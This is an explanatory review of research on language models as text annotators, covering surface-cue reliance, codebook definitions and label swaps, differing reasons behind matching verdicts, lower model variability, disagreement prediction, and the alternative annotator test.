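An annotator can point to words in a text and still pick the wrong ones. Suppose a developer changes two colours on a checkout page and writes "Fix up the look of the checkout page" as the commit message. Nothing was broken, so the commit is perfective. But "fix" usually accompanies bug fixes, and an annotator who relies on that word will label the commit corrective. Relying on the word gives the right label on most other commits, so an annotator can score high accuracy despite this habit.

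Several researchers attribute models' errors to reliance on surface cues. They claim that models label by visible features that usually accompany a reason, and err when the two don't occur together. The word "fix", for example, is real evidence of what a developer meant, and human readers use it too. Relying on such a feature is a mistake only when the rest of the text shows that it is misleading.

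Three kinds of result would support the claim:

- Errors concentrate where the cue misleads. A model does worse on commits like the colour change than on commits where "fix" refers to a defect.
- Labels change when someone edits the cue but not the meaning. Writing "Freshen up" in place of "Fix up" should leave the label as it was.
- Labels ignore the codebook's definition. If a codebook counts every change to a page's appearance as corrective, a model that still answers "perfective" is going by what the words usually mean.

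### When a label's name and its definition conflict

Political scientists are well placed to test whether models follow definitions, because they use detailed codebooks to turn news reports into data. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models news reports that each named two parties, and asked for a label for what one party had done to the other. There are 15 labels, and the topic of a report often doesn't settle which one applies. For example, three reports containing the words "hunger strike" could need different labels. The label is "threaten" if an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, "protest" if the activist carries it out, and "yield" if the activist ends it after negotiations.

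With only the label names, the models' average F1 across labels was 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and worked examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, found a similar result for concepts such as protest and political violence. According to the summary in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), the validity of the labels in that study depended heavily on whether the model received the codebook's text or only a label's name.

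He and colleagues then reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing the definitions or the reports. This changed 21.2% of the labels on a set of 312 examples, but accuracy barely changed (0.619 before, 0.625 after) because about as many labels became right as became wrong. Halterman and Keith also found that every model they tested was sensitive to the order of the categories. Researchers can test for this at the start of a project because the test needs no human labels.

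Renaming the labels had a larger effect. With neutral names such as "LABEL_1", the models still reached an F1 of 0.519 with the full codebook, so they can apply a definition without help from the label's name. The researchers then attached each definition to another label's name, for example giving the definition of protest the name "mobilize". The models' F1 against the new pairing was 0.081, partly because the prompt's instructions and some of its definitions still used the old names in their old sense.

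In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made similar swaps on three collections of political texts and recorded whether each answer matched the swapped definition, the original human label or neither. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged over ten different swaps. The last column shows how often a random guess would match the swapped definition.

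| Texts | Labels | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Neither | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of US protests | 8 | 11% | 56% | 33% | 13% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 13% | 21% | 66% | 8% |
| Sentences from party platforms | 49 | 3% | 30% | 67% | 2% |

The model followed the swapped definitions about as often as random guessing would. In a smaller test of 200 texts per collection, Llama 3.3 70B, which is ten times larger, followed them 24.5% of the time on each of the first two collections and never on the third. It kept the original label about half the time.

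Even so, the definitions influenced the models' answers without determining them. On the Pakistani reports, Mistral reached an F1 of about 0.55 with the ordinary codebook, but it kept the original label only 21% of the time after the definitions were swapped. If it had ignored the definitions, the swap would have changed little.

These experiments are also artificial. A person given a codebook that defined "march" as a strike would probably ask whether the entries had been mixed up, and neither team gave people the same test. In practice, a researcher's definition of a familiar term is more likely to differ slightly from the usual one. For example, two studies by the same researchers defined "adaptive" commits differently. The swaps suggest that a model might fall back on the convention it knows best, but Mishra and colleagues note that they tested new pairings of names and definitions, not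 new boundaries between categories. A researcher with an unusual definition could try a neutral label name, which He and colleagues' models handled fairly well.

### High scores without the definition

Accuracy can't show whether a model applied the definition if the model can score well without it. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on thousands of human-labelled texts and then repeated the swaps. In all six combinations of model and collection, fine-tuning made the model more accurate under the ordinary codebook and increased how often it kept the original label after a swap, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The rate at which it followed the swapped definition rose reliably in only one combination, by two points. Training had taught the models to reproduce the existing labels rather than apply the codebook.

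Adding examples to the prompt had a similar effect. For each new text, the researchers retrieved the most similar texts that people had already labelled and showed them to the model. Mistral's F1 rose from 0.548 to 0.774 on the Pakistani reports and from 0.404 to 0.551 on the party platforms. A method that uses no definition and copies the most common label among the retrieved texts achieved 74% to 93% of the same gain, so most of the improvement came from resemblance to the labelled texts.

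Examples can also override a revised definition. When Mishra and colleagues gave every definition a new label but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral's F1 for the new labels was about 0.02. When they relabelled the examples to match, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the collection. Someone who revises a codebook during a project therefore needs to relabel the examples in the prompt too, or the model will keep applying the old version.

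The way researchers choose test items can also let models score well by relying on a surface cue. *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning* (Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 146 pairs of code from Java projects, each a method before and after a refactoring. In 84 pairs the developer had moved part of the method into a new one, and in 62 they had renamed a variable. The models had to say which version was clearer and easier to maintain, or call it a tie. GPT-5 mini matched the human judgement on 91.8% of the pairs and Llama 4 Scout on 82.9%.

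The human judgement favoured the refactored version in every pair, because the researchers kept only refactorings that two reviewers had confirmed as correct. A program that always chose the refactored version would score 100%. Refactored code tends to have shorter methods and better names, so a model that just rewarded neatness would also do very well. A reviewer can also confirm that a refactoring is correct without preferring the result.

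Four of the researchers read the 33 pairs on which at least one model had chosen the original or a tie, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Pairs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 13 | The model judged a new method on its own and overlooked what it shared with the rest of the class |
| Overgeneralisation | 10 | The model took shortened or relocated code for deleted code, or simpler code for better code |
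| Style and naming | 8 | The model treated tidy formatting or consistent names as quality |
| Misread prompt | 2 | The model evaluated the wrong snippet or lost part of the input |

Errors are more common where a reader needs information that the snippet doesn't contain. At least one model disagreed with the reviewers on 29% of the pairs with a new method, compared with 15% of those with a renamed variable. In a pair from the Graal project, for example, GPT-5 mini preferred the original because the new method "may lose functionality", although the method only gathered repeated checks in one place.

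The evidence for reliance on style is weaker, partly because the examples conflict with the scoring. In a pair from Cyberduck, Llama chose the refactored version because its formatting looked cleaner, but the reviewers had rejected that version for adding redundancy. The scoring always counts choosing the refactored version as agreement with people. If this description of the reviewers' view is right, the reference answer for that pair is wrong, and Llama's bias towards neat formatting raised its score.

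The agreement between the two models doesn't suggest a strong shared habit either. The paper reports a kappa of 0.73 between them, but its counts give about 0.09, because both models nearly always chose the refactored version. By those counts, they rejected the same refactoring in only four of the 33 pairs (the text gives 21), and independent errors would produce about two. A better test of whether neatness misleads models would include many refactorings that tidied the code but damaged its design.

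### Stated and implied content

Models might also do better on what a text states than on what it implies. In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) studied 265 pull requests whose developers had shared a ChatGPT conversation, and scored the developers' prompts from 0 to 2 on three qualities. The qualities describe how developers phrase requests, not why they make them, but a scorer must still decide how much an unstated hint counts.

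- Context is how firmly the prompt refers to concrete material, such as code or an error message.
- Specificity is how precisely it defines the task.
- Verification is whether it offers a way to check the answer. A request for white text with a black outline scores 2, because anyone can look at the resulting image. A request to remove duplication from a type definition only implies a check, namely that the new version should mean the same as the old one.

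Two researchers scored 80 of the prompts without seeing the model's scores and settled disagreements with help from a third. ChatGPT 5.1 and 5.2 scored the prompts using the same definitions. The table uses weighted kappa to compare the model's scores with the agreed human scores. Bias is the average difference between the model's score and the human score. The last two columns, calculated from the published averages, give the total points by which the model scored too high and too low across the 80 prompts.

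| Quality | Weighted kappa | Bias | Points too high | Points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 0.526 | −0.450 | 1 | 37 |
| Specificity | 0.431 | −0.200 | 5 | 21 |
| Verification | 0.316 | −0.037 | 12 | 15 |

Nearly all the errors on context were in the same direction. Sserunjogi and colleagues suggest that the model needs more explicit evidence than people do before it gives a high score, which fits the idea that models give credit only for what is explicit in the text. But the scoring rules give 2 points only if a prompt identifies the place to change and supplies supporting evidence. The model may have applied that rule more strictly than the researchers did, in which case it followed the codebook more closely.

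When scoring verification, the model erred in both directions, and its errors depended on the kind of prompt. Where developers had adopted ChatGPT's code, kappa between the model and the human scores was only 0.073. The researchers attribute this to developers often leaving the standard of correctness implicit or spreading it over several messages. Where developers had not used the code, the prompts often contained explicit evaluation, and kappa was 0.667. The paper doesn't show individual prompts that the model misjudged, so readers can't check the explanation.

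The claim about cues predicts this contrast, but the human scores are too unreliable to prove much. Before the two researchers discussed their disagreements, their weighted kappa ranged from −0.573 to 0.563 across the three qualities and four pull request outcomes. At their lowest raw agreement, they gave the same score to 3 of 13 prompts. On verification, for prompts that led to an explanation but no code, the researchers' kappa with each other was −0.043 and the model's kappa with their agreed scores was −0.075, so neither agreement was better than chance.

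The strongest evidence against the model comes from the verification scores for the 27 prompts whose code developers adopted. The researchers agreed with each other at 0.467, well above the model's 0.073. The pattern reversed for the specificity of prompts from closed pull requests, where agreement was −0.573 between the researchers and 0.581 between the model and the scores they later settled on. Both comparisons involve very few prompts.

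Researchers analysing interviews attach short codes to passages and later group them into themes. A code can record a passage's literal or underlying meaning. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) had models write codes for interviews about software engineers' well-being. Four experts rated 24 sets of these codes on eight criteria, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The balance of literal and underlying meaning scored lowest, at 2.59, and the explanations for choosing each passage scored highest, at 3.21. The experts commented that most codes stayed too close to the surface.

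The prompt had asked for this by telling the model to code "semantically", which means recording literal meaning. Nobody rated human codes on the same scale, so we can't tell whether people would have scored above 2.59. In an earlier comparison, the experts saw human and model codes for the same passage without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's codes 58 times out of 95 (61%) and praised some of them for capturing what metaphors meant and what the speaker had only implied. The low score is therefore weak evidence that models can't find underlying meaning.

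### Literal questions that models get wrong

If models struggled only with the deeper meaning of a text, they would do well on questions about whether it mentions something. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) tests this on 263 comments in which master's students explained why they thought a piece of code was or wasn't vulnerable to attack. Human annotators had marked which of nine codes applied to each comment. Three of the codes cover mentions of a variable or method name, a line number or a relevant keyword. Others cover whether the writer describes a possible attack, finds no vulnerability or is unsure.

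The researchers asked four models to fill in the labels of one annotator at a time. The table gives the kappa between the models' labels and the human labels for the most detailed prompt, on comments where the annotator and a human reviewer had agreed.

| Code | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a variable or method name | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
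| Mentions a line number | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Mentions a relevant keyword | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Average of these three | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Average of the other six | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Two models did slightly better on the mentions and two did slightly worse. The best results, 0.82 for DeepSeek and 0.85 for Qwen, were on whether the writer had concluded that there was no vulnerability. These results don't fit the simple account in which models read the surface well and fail only on deeper meaning.

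The three codes are less literal than their names suggest. The researchers' example of a comment that mentions a line number begins "In this line" and contains no number. Their example of a comment without a relevant keyword is "I don't see any vulnerabilities", although a newcomer might think "vulnerabilities" is highly relevant. "Debug" is a variable name in one of the code snippets and an ordinary technical term elsewhere. An annotator needs to know the task to apply any of these codes.

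Some of the models' mistakes look like reliance on surface cues. GPT-5 treated every occurrence of "vulnerable" as a relevant keyword, and the word "debug" misled Qwen. GPT-5 and Claude sometimes took phrases such as "it is likely that" as a sign that the writer was unsure when the human annotators did not. Other mistakes follow no cue. DeepSeek found a relevant keyword in "I am not very sure it is a vulnerable line" but none in "I don't think any of the lines are vulnerable", although both contain the word "vulnerable".

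The format of the task may have caused some of the errors. Each model had to fill in nine columns for about 65 comments at once, and the researchers had excluded models that returned the wrong number of rows. With one prompt, GPT-5 marked a variable name as present in every comment, which gives a kappa of 0. Trouble with long tables would make both literal and interpretive labels less accurate. Labelling one comment at a time would show how much the format contributed to the errors.

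Average kappa rose from 0.37 when the models had only the names of the codes to 0.42 when they also had definitions and examples, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Human agreement looks far higher, at 0.93 to 0.98 depending on the code, but the reviewers could see the first annotator's labels while checking them, so two people working separately would probably have agreed less.

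### Other explanations for the same errors

When a model sees only a snippet, missing context can look like reliance on surface cues. Amorim and colleagues cited missing context as the most common cause of disagreement, and it may also explain why models that saw a single file named generic motives for refactoring. Supplying the context and checking whether the errors disappear would separate the two explanations. For commits, adding the diff to the message barely changed agreement with human labels, but that test is weak because the message usually states the purpose already.

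Missing context can't explain all the errors in He and colleagues' experiment, because the reports contained information that the models failed to use. An older system designed for the same task, which checks a report against hand-written statements in a fixed sequence, reached an F1 of 0.824, compared with 0.633 for the models with the best codebook. It separates what a party did from what the party promised or stopped doing, the distinction in the hunger-strike example. Larger models might use more of the information in the reports, since the four tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

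A vague codebook can also cause errors that look like a model's fault. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a Llama model and Gemma 4 31B labelled the Pakistani reports of political violence from the same codebook, and both did worst on the category "other". According to the paper, a weakness that appears in both models is better explained by a common source than by a fault in one of them. That source could well be the codebook, because "other" has no features of its own and depends on how clearly the codebook defines the remaining categories. It could also be the human labels or habits that the two models share.

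Human labellers also use surface cues, and this is the hardest explanation to rule out. It is probably why agents that read the code lost marks on the commit that was described as a fix in its message but only tidied the code. Martinez Montes and colleagues suspect that the experts in their blind comparison preferred the model's codes partly because they were polished and easy to read. One commenter warned that a persuasive explanation could make a weak code look better than it was.

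Ordinary texts can't separate these explanations, but edited ones can. For commits, a researcher could write four versions that cross the wording of the message with what the diff does:

| | Message with "fix" | Message without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Diff repairs a defect** | Fix negative basket total | Stop basket total from going negative |
| **Diff changes two colours** | Fix up the look of the checkout page | Freshen up the look of the checkout page |

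An annotator who labels by meaning gives both commits in a table row the same label, and one who labels by the word "fix" gives both commits in a column the same label. People should also label the edited commits, with each person seeing only one version of a commit. Their labels will probably shift a little with the wording, because "fix" is evidence. If the model's labels shift much more than theirs, the model is relying on the word more than a careful reader would. Missing context can't explain that difference because both commits in a row have the same diff, and the codebook can't explain it because the people and the model use the same one.

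## When the verdicts match but the reasons differ

Two maintainers might both reject a pull request, one because it has no tests and the other because the project doesn't need the feature. Someone studying why maintainers reject pull requests would have to count this as a disagreement. Similarly, a model that reaches the same verdicts as people may do so for different reasons.

People often reach the same answer for different reasons. In one reading task, annotators decide whether one statement makes another true, false or neither, and write a sentence explaining their choice. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the explanations in two collections of these answers into eight kinds, such as noting that the text doesn't mention something or drawing on general knowledge. When all four annotators chose the same answer, pairs of their explanations were of the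 same kind 76% of the time in one collection and 62% in the other.

In the first statement of one item, an author begins with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the second statement says they weren't realistic. Three of the four annotators in one collection answered "false". One argued that someone writing on the subject would probably have had sensible hunches, and another that the author had given evidence for them. The third said only that the text doesn't call them unrealistic. The fourth annotator gave nearly the same reason as the third but answered "neither".

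How often reasons differ depends on how finely one sorts them. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) had found that annotators gave the same answer with very different explanations on only 16 of 122 items in the collection with the 62% figure.

A person can also change their reason while keeping the same answer. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had people judge statements first against a photo's caption and later against the photo itself. The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations, all from items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 234 pairs the person kept both the answer and the reason, and in 157 they kept the answer but gave a new reason. A new reason is often sensible because the photo contains new evidence, but comparing only the answers would have missed the change.

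### Moral verdicts and their grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares the grounds that people and models give for moral verdicts. It uses 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, a public test of moral judgement, with 100 each on everyday right and wrong, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people from a pool of five judged each scenario, and seven models did the same task.

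Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict of the three people in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. Four smaller open models matched it in 78.5% to 85.9%. The people agreed with each other in 88.1%.

The paper reports a kappa of about 0.85 between the three leading models and the human majority, compared with 0.755 among the people. These figures aren't comparable because they imply different levels of chance agreement, 22% for the models and 51% for the people, probably because the researchers pooled the labels from all five parts of the test for the models. With chance agreement of 51%, the models' kappa would be about 0.77.

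In three of the five parts, annotators also chose their reasons from a fixed list. In the everyday cases, anyone who judged an action wrong picked one or more of ten principles: harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice, making amends, doing good, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom, and respect. The researchers compared two annotators' choices using Jaccard overlap, the number of principles both picked divided by the number at least one picked.

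Suppose a man promises to keep a friend's secret and then tells it at a party. Ana and Ben both judge this wrong. Ana picks promise-keeping and respect as her reasons, and Ben picks promise-keeping and harm. They share one of the three principles they picked between them, so their overlap is 1/3, or 0.33. The overlap ranges from 0 for entirely different picks to 1 for identical ones.

The table shows the average agreement on grounds within and between groups. The first two rows are Jaccard overlaps. The last two are shares of matching answers, because annotators could choose only one answer for those.

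| Grounds | Among people | Among leading models | Among open models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday cases: principles | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Duties: principles | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Duties: what is wrong or right with the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Justice: reason | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

The leading models give much the same reasons as one another (an overlap of 0.687), while people differ a good deal (0.420). The overlap between people and models is 0.350, which is best compared with the overlap among people. That gap of 0.07 is modest, and it might be smaller for the leading models alone, because the 0.350 includes smaller models.

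The better evidence of a difference is that the models' choices lean in a consistent direction. In the everyday cases, respect made up 25.7% of the principles the leading models named, against 18.4% for people. People more often named promise-keeping, truthfulness and harm, with harm at 41.3% against the models' 34.7%. The paper's conclusion lists harm among the grounds that models favour, but this is true only of the duty cases.

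In the duty cases, one person reminds another of a duty and gets an excuse. Annotators judged whether the excuse was reasonable and then classified it as "impossible to fulfil", "irrelevant", "morally right" or "morally wrong". People most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time and the open models 55.8%. In these cases, people named promise-keeping more often than any other principle, and the models named it much less often.

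In one case, a driver refuses to pay at a toll booth because the car is stolen. All three people and every model rejected this excuse. Two of the people marked it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether the driver owes the toll, but every model marked it morally wrong.

The theft may have influenced the models' choice because it is the most striking thing in the text, much as the word "fix" in a commit message might influence an annotator. But several models also chose "morally wrong" when someone declined to walk the dog because they had walked it yesterday, and nothing in that text is striking. Perhaps they took the category to mean that neglecting the duty is wrong. If so, a clearer definition might remove much of the gap, but the researchers tried only one prompt.

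How often a model agreed with human verdicts didn't predict how closely its reasons matched people's. Claude and Gemini matched the human majority almost equally often (88.9% and 88.7%), but Claude's mix of reasons was close to people's, while Gemini's was considerably further away.

The models in this study gave grounds for their own verdicts and didn't label grounds that someone else had stated, so the results don't show that a model would misread "he broke his promise" in a text. The findings are more relevant when the text gives no reason and the annotator has to supply one, as with the undocumented refactorings. A model might then put down the ground it would give itself, though the study didn't test this. Machidon and colleagues also point out that a model's stated ground may not be what produced its verdict. The human sample is also narrow, since all five annotators came from a broadly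 Central European background.

### Grounds in other people's texts

Models do better when they label the moral grounds in texts that other people wrote. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tested three models on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. The models marked whether each text expressed any of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers counted the model as one more annotator and estimated the right labels with a variant of the Dawid-Skene method described earlier, so that they didn't have to assume any annotator was correct.

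By that standard, the models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. On average they missed 19.4% of the concerns present, while people missed 52.7%. They also marked absent concerns more often (16.1% against 10.1%), and the gap was sometimes much larger. Among tweets that didn't express care, Claude Sonnet 4 marked it in 35.8% and people marked it in 6.9%.

No human annotator found a moral concern in a Reddit comment urging the owner of a missing cat to report the theft to the police. Claude found three, including authority, because the writer appeals to the police. An independent expert sided with the models in most such cases, but finding authority in a suggestion to call the police seems too broad a reading. The models in *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) also leaned towards finding moral content, marking 59% of 150 passages as moralising when 73 (49%) were. Their labels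 were closer to student annotators' labels than to those of experts, who agreed with each other most.

Both results fit earlier evidence that models are better at finding stated reasons than at inferring unstated ones. A researcher who counts grounds would still have to correct for the extra grounds.

### Why models vary less than people

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured the spread of views on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The dilemmas had drawn 51,776 replies, each with a verdict and a reason. The researchers asked ten models for as many replies to each dilemma as people had written. For the best models, the share of replies calling the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. The gap was small where nearly everyone agreed, but it grew to about 34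 points where people were almost evenly divided, because the models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

The models' reasons were also less varied. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the replies into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both, but autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The difference was smaller within a single dilemma. On a scale where 1 means every value is equally common, people scored 0.57 and the models 0.46.

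Part of the explanation is that a hundred answers from one model all come from the same program, with some randomness in its choice of words, while a hundred people bring different habits and experience. Among the annotators whom Hong and colleagues tracked, one relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations, and two others did so in 16% and 20%.

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which narrows the spread of its answers further. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after this stage. Afterwards, their answers varied about a tenth as much, and their systematic errors were generally larger.

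The prompt also matters, because a model asked for the best label tends to give the most likely one every time. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with values that people tend to cite on a topic, the models' match with people improved by 64.3% and the diversity of the models' values by 13.1%. Mixing different models helped less, reducing the average gap from 25 points to 22.

A single label per item hides how much people disagree, even when it is the label most would choose. Suppose that for each of 100 rejected pull requests, six out of ten readers think it was a duplicate and four think the code was poor. Majority labelling would mark all 100 as duplicates, and a model that reproduced those labels would score 100%. The original votes would show that the reason for each rejection is in doubt. They wouldn't show that 40 were rejected for poor code, because they measure only how unsure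 the readers are, not the reason each maintainer had. With moral dilemmas, researchers often want to know the spread of answers itself, since people really do hold different views.

Models disagree more often on texts that people also disagree on. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 models and three doctoral students labelled texts from 14 political science studies. In the half of the studies where the students agreed more, two randomly chosen models would differ on 7.5% of the texts the students labelled unanimously and 25% of the texts they disagreed on. In the other half, the figures were 8.5% and 23.9%. Researchers can therefore use disagreement among models to find doubtful texts, but the models will still agree on many texts that divide people.

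### Predicting human disagreement

A researcher can ask a model to predict disagreement among annotators instead of inferring it from repeated answers. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether step-by-step reasoning improves such predictions. They used datasets in which several people had labelled each text for hate speech or emotion, or had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers.

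The researchers compared ordinary models that answered directly, the same models when told to reason first, and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which developers trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. They also varied the models' size, whether the prompt included examples, and how the models expressed disagreement, for a total of 60 set-ups. To express disagreement, a model either estimated the share of people who would say yes or gave a single label ten times, with the share of yes answers as its estimate.

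On contested items, where between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority, asking a model for the share directly gave an estimate closer to the human figure in 98% of comparisons. The table gives the average error on these items for direct estimates made without examples in the prompt. An error of 0.20 means the model was off by 20 percentage points.

| Task | Answered directly | Told to reason first | Trained to reason |
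|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful chatbot answer | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Prompting an ordinary model to reason first gave the best average on all five tasks. Models trained to reason did worse, but on four of the tasks they still beat ordinary models that answered directly. The paper's summary, that training models to reason harms their predictions of disagreement, is therefore true mainly in comparison with prompted reasoning. Making the trained models think for longer didn't reliably help.

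None of these averages is good. On contested items the human share always lies between a third and two thirds, so a program that answered "half" every time would never be wrong by more than 17 points. That program couldn't tell contested items from settled ones, but the models' larger errors mean that they often predicted a clear majority where there was none, or predicted the wrong majority.

Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases on which a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the annotation guideline and treated it as if everyone would apply it in the same way, while the ordinary model's output took account of differences in people's backgrounds. They suggest that training on mathematics and programming, where problems have one right answer, encourages the reasoning model's approach.

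Amin and colleagues found something similar in newer models. When asked what share of a group would find a comment toxic, models with reasoning switched on tended to shift to judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. According to *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the content of the reasoning largely determines which answer ranks first but captures finer degrees of uncertainty poorly. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed.

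### When a model estimates a group's view better than its members do

Low variation is a defect in a model that is supposed to reproduce a range of views, but it is an advantage in one that estimates their average. Amin and colleagues build their case for models on this point. They define the target as the average judgement of a group, such as the share of women who would find a comment toxic. Nobody can observe that share directly, so people and models can both only estimate it. If $k$ estimates are averaged, the expected squared error is

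$$\text{bias}^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

where bias is the systematic error, $V$ is the variance of a single estimate around its own average, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between the estimates' errors. Only the last term shrinks as $k$ grows.

Suppose 60% of a group finds a comment toxic. A yes-or-no answer from one randomly chosen member is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of that share, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that always answers 85% is off by 25 points, but its squared error is only 0.0625. Averaging the answers of about four members gives a similar expected squared error, 0.24 / 4 = 0.06.

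The researchers found much the same in practice with 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of a target group. A single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' own ratings. Models also estimated the group's view more accurately than people did, including people from the group itself. People were especially inaccurate about groups they didn't belong to.

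In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 555 Americans to rate how appropriate various behaviours are in various places, such as reading in church, and asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average ratings. Its predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings were. The comparison favours the model, because the participants were giving their own views, not trying to guess the average. The model also made some large errors, such as predicting 3.0 out of 9 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7. Later models from three companies made correlated errors, so averaging their predictions wouldn't remove the mistakes.

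According to Amin and colleagues, a model has the advantage when the group is broad, when a researcher can afford only a few human labels, or when the available annotators come from outside the group. Its errors grow as the group becomes smaller or more specific, and people were better than most models at identifying how non-binary people's judgements differ from men's. Amin and colleagues tested only toxicity and the safety of chatbot conversations, and warn that the results may not carry over to moral questions. Russo and colleagues' data support the warning. On dilemmas that divide people evenly, an average error of 34 points means a squared error of at least 0.116, so a model's estimate is at best about as accurate as one based on two people's verdicts.

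When the labels are reasons, the argument applies only if the researcher wants to know how a group of readers would label a text. Much work on the purpose of commits fits that description. The readers are a broad group, and often a single researcher does the labelling, so a model may estimate the typical reading better than that researcher does. The argument doesn't apply if the researcher wants the decision-maker's own reason, which isn't an average of readers' interpretations. Even a perfect prediction of how most readers would label "Dropping ALPN support" would not reveal the developer's reason.

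It is also doubtful that the conditions hold for specialists such as kernel developers, whose shared knowledge may be scarce in a model's training text. Neither Amin and colleagues nor Strimling and colleagues asked models to estimate which grounds a group would give. Machidon and colleagues' results suggest that this would be harder than estimating verdicts, because the models' choice of grounds differed from people's in a consistent direction. Averaging repeated answers would not remove that bias.

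## Deciding when a model may stand in for a human annotator

Suppose three people have each labelled the same 100 commits, and a researcher wants a model to label 5,000 more. The researcher can judge the model as they would a new human annotator, who should agree with the group about as well as its members agree with each other. This is fairer than requiring a fixed kappa or accuracy score, because no single score marks a model as good enough and people don't agree perfectly either. Two statistical tests use this standard to give a yes-or-no decision for a whole task. A model that passes will still mislabel some items, so researchers also need ways to choose which labels a person should check.

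### Leaving out one annotator at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each human annotator in turn. If Ana, Ben and Cara labelled the commits, the test has five steps:

1. Set Ana's labels aside. On each commit, count how many of the others (Ben and Cara) agree with the model and how many agree with Ana.
2. Work out the share of commits on which the model matched the others at least as well as Ana did, and the share on which Ana matched them at least as well as the model did. A tie counts towards both shares, so they can add up to more than 100%.
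3. Subtract a margin, called epsilon (ε), from Ana's share, because her labels cost far more than the model's.
4. Run a paired t-test, which compares the two on the same commits, to see whether the model's share is reliably higher than Ana's reduced share.
5. Repeat the steps for Ben and for Cara, and accept the model if it comes out ahead of at least half of the annotators.

For example, say the model does at least as well as Ana on 80% of the commits and Ana does at least as well as the model on 85%. Then Ana did better on 20% of them, the model did better on 15%, and they tied on the other 65%. Score each commit 1 if Ana did better, −1 if the model did better and 0 for a tie. The average score is 0.05 and its standard deviation is about 0.59. With 100 commits and an epsilon of 0.1,

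$$t = \frac{0.05 - 0.10}{0.59/\sqrt{100}} \approx -0.85$$

At the 5% level, t would have to be below about −1.66, so the model fails against Ana. With 400 commits and the same percentages, t is about −1.70 and the model passes. The model is no better than before, but the larger sample is enough to rule out a true advantage for Ana of 10 points or more.

The model narrowly passes against Ana, with a p-value of about 0.045, before correcting for the tests against Ben and Cara. Calderon and colleagues recommend the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which sets a stricter threshold when several related tests could each succeed by luck. If the results for Ben and Cara were identical to Ana's, all three p-values would have to be below about 0.027, and the model would fail against all three annotators. It would need a little over 500 commits to pass.

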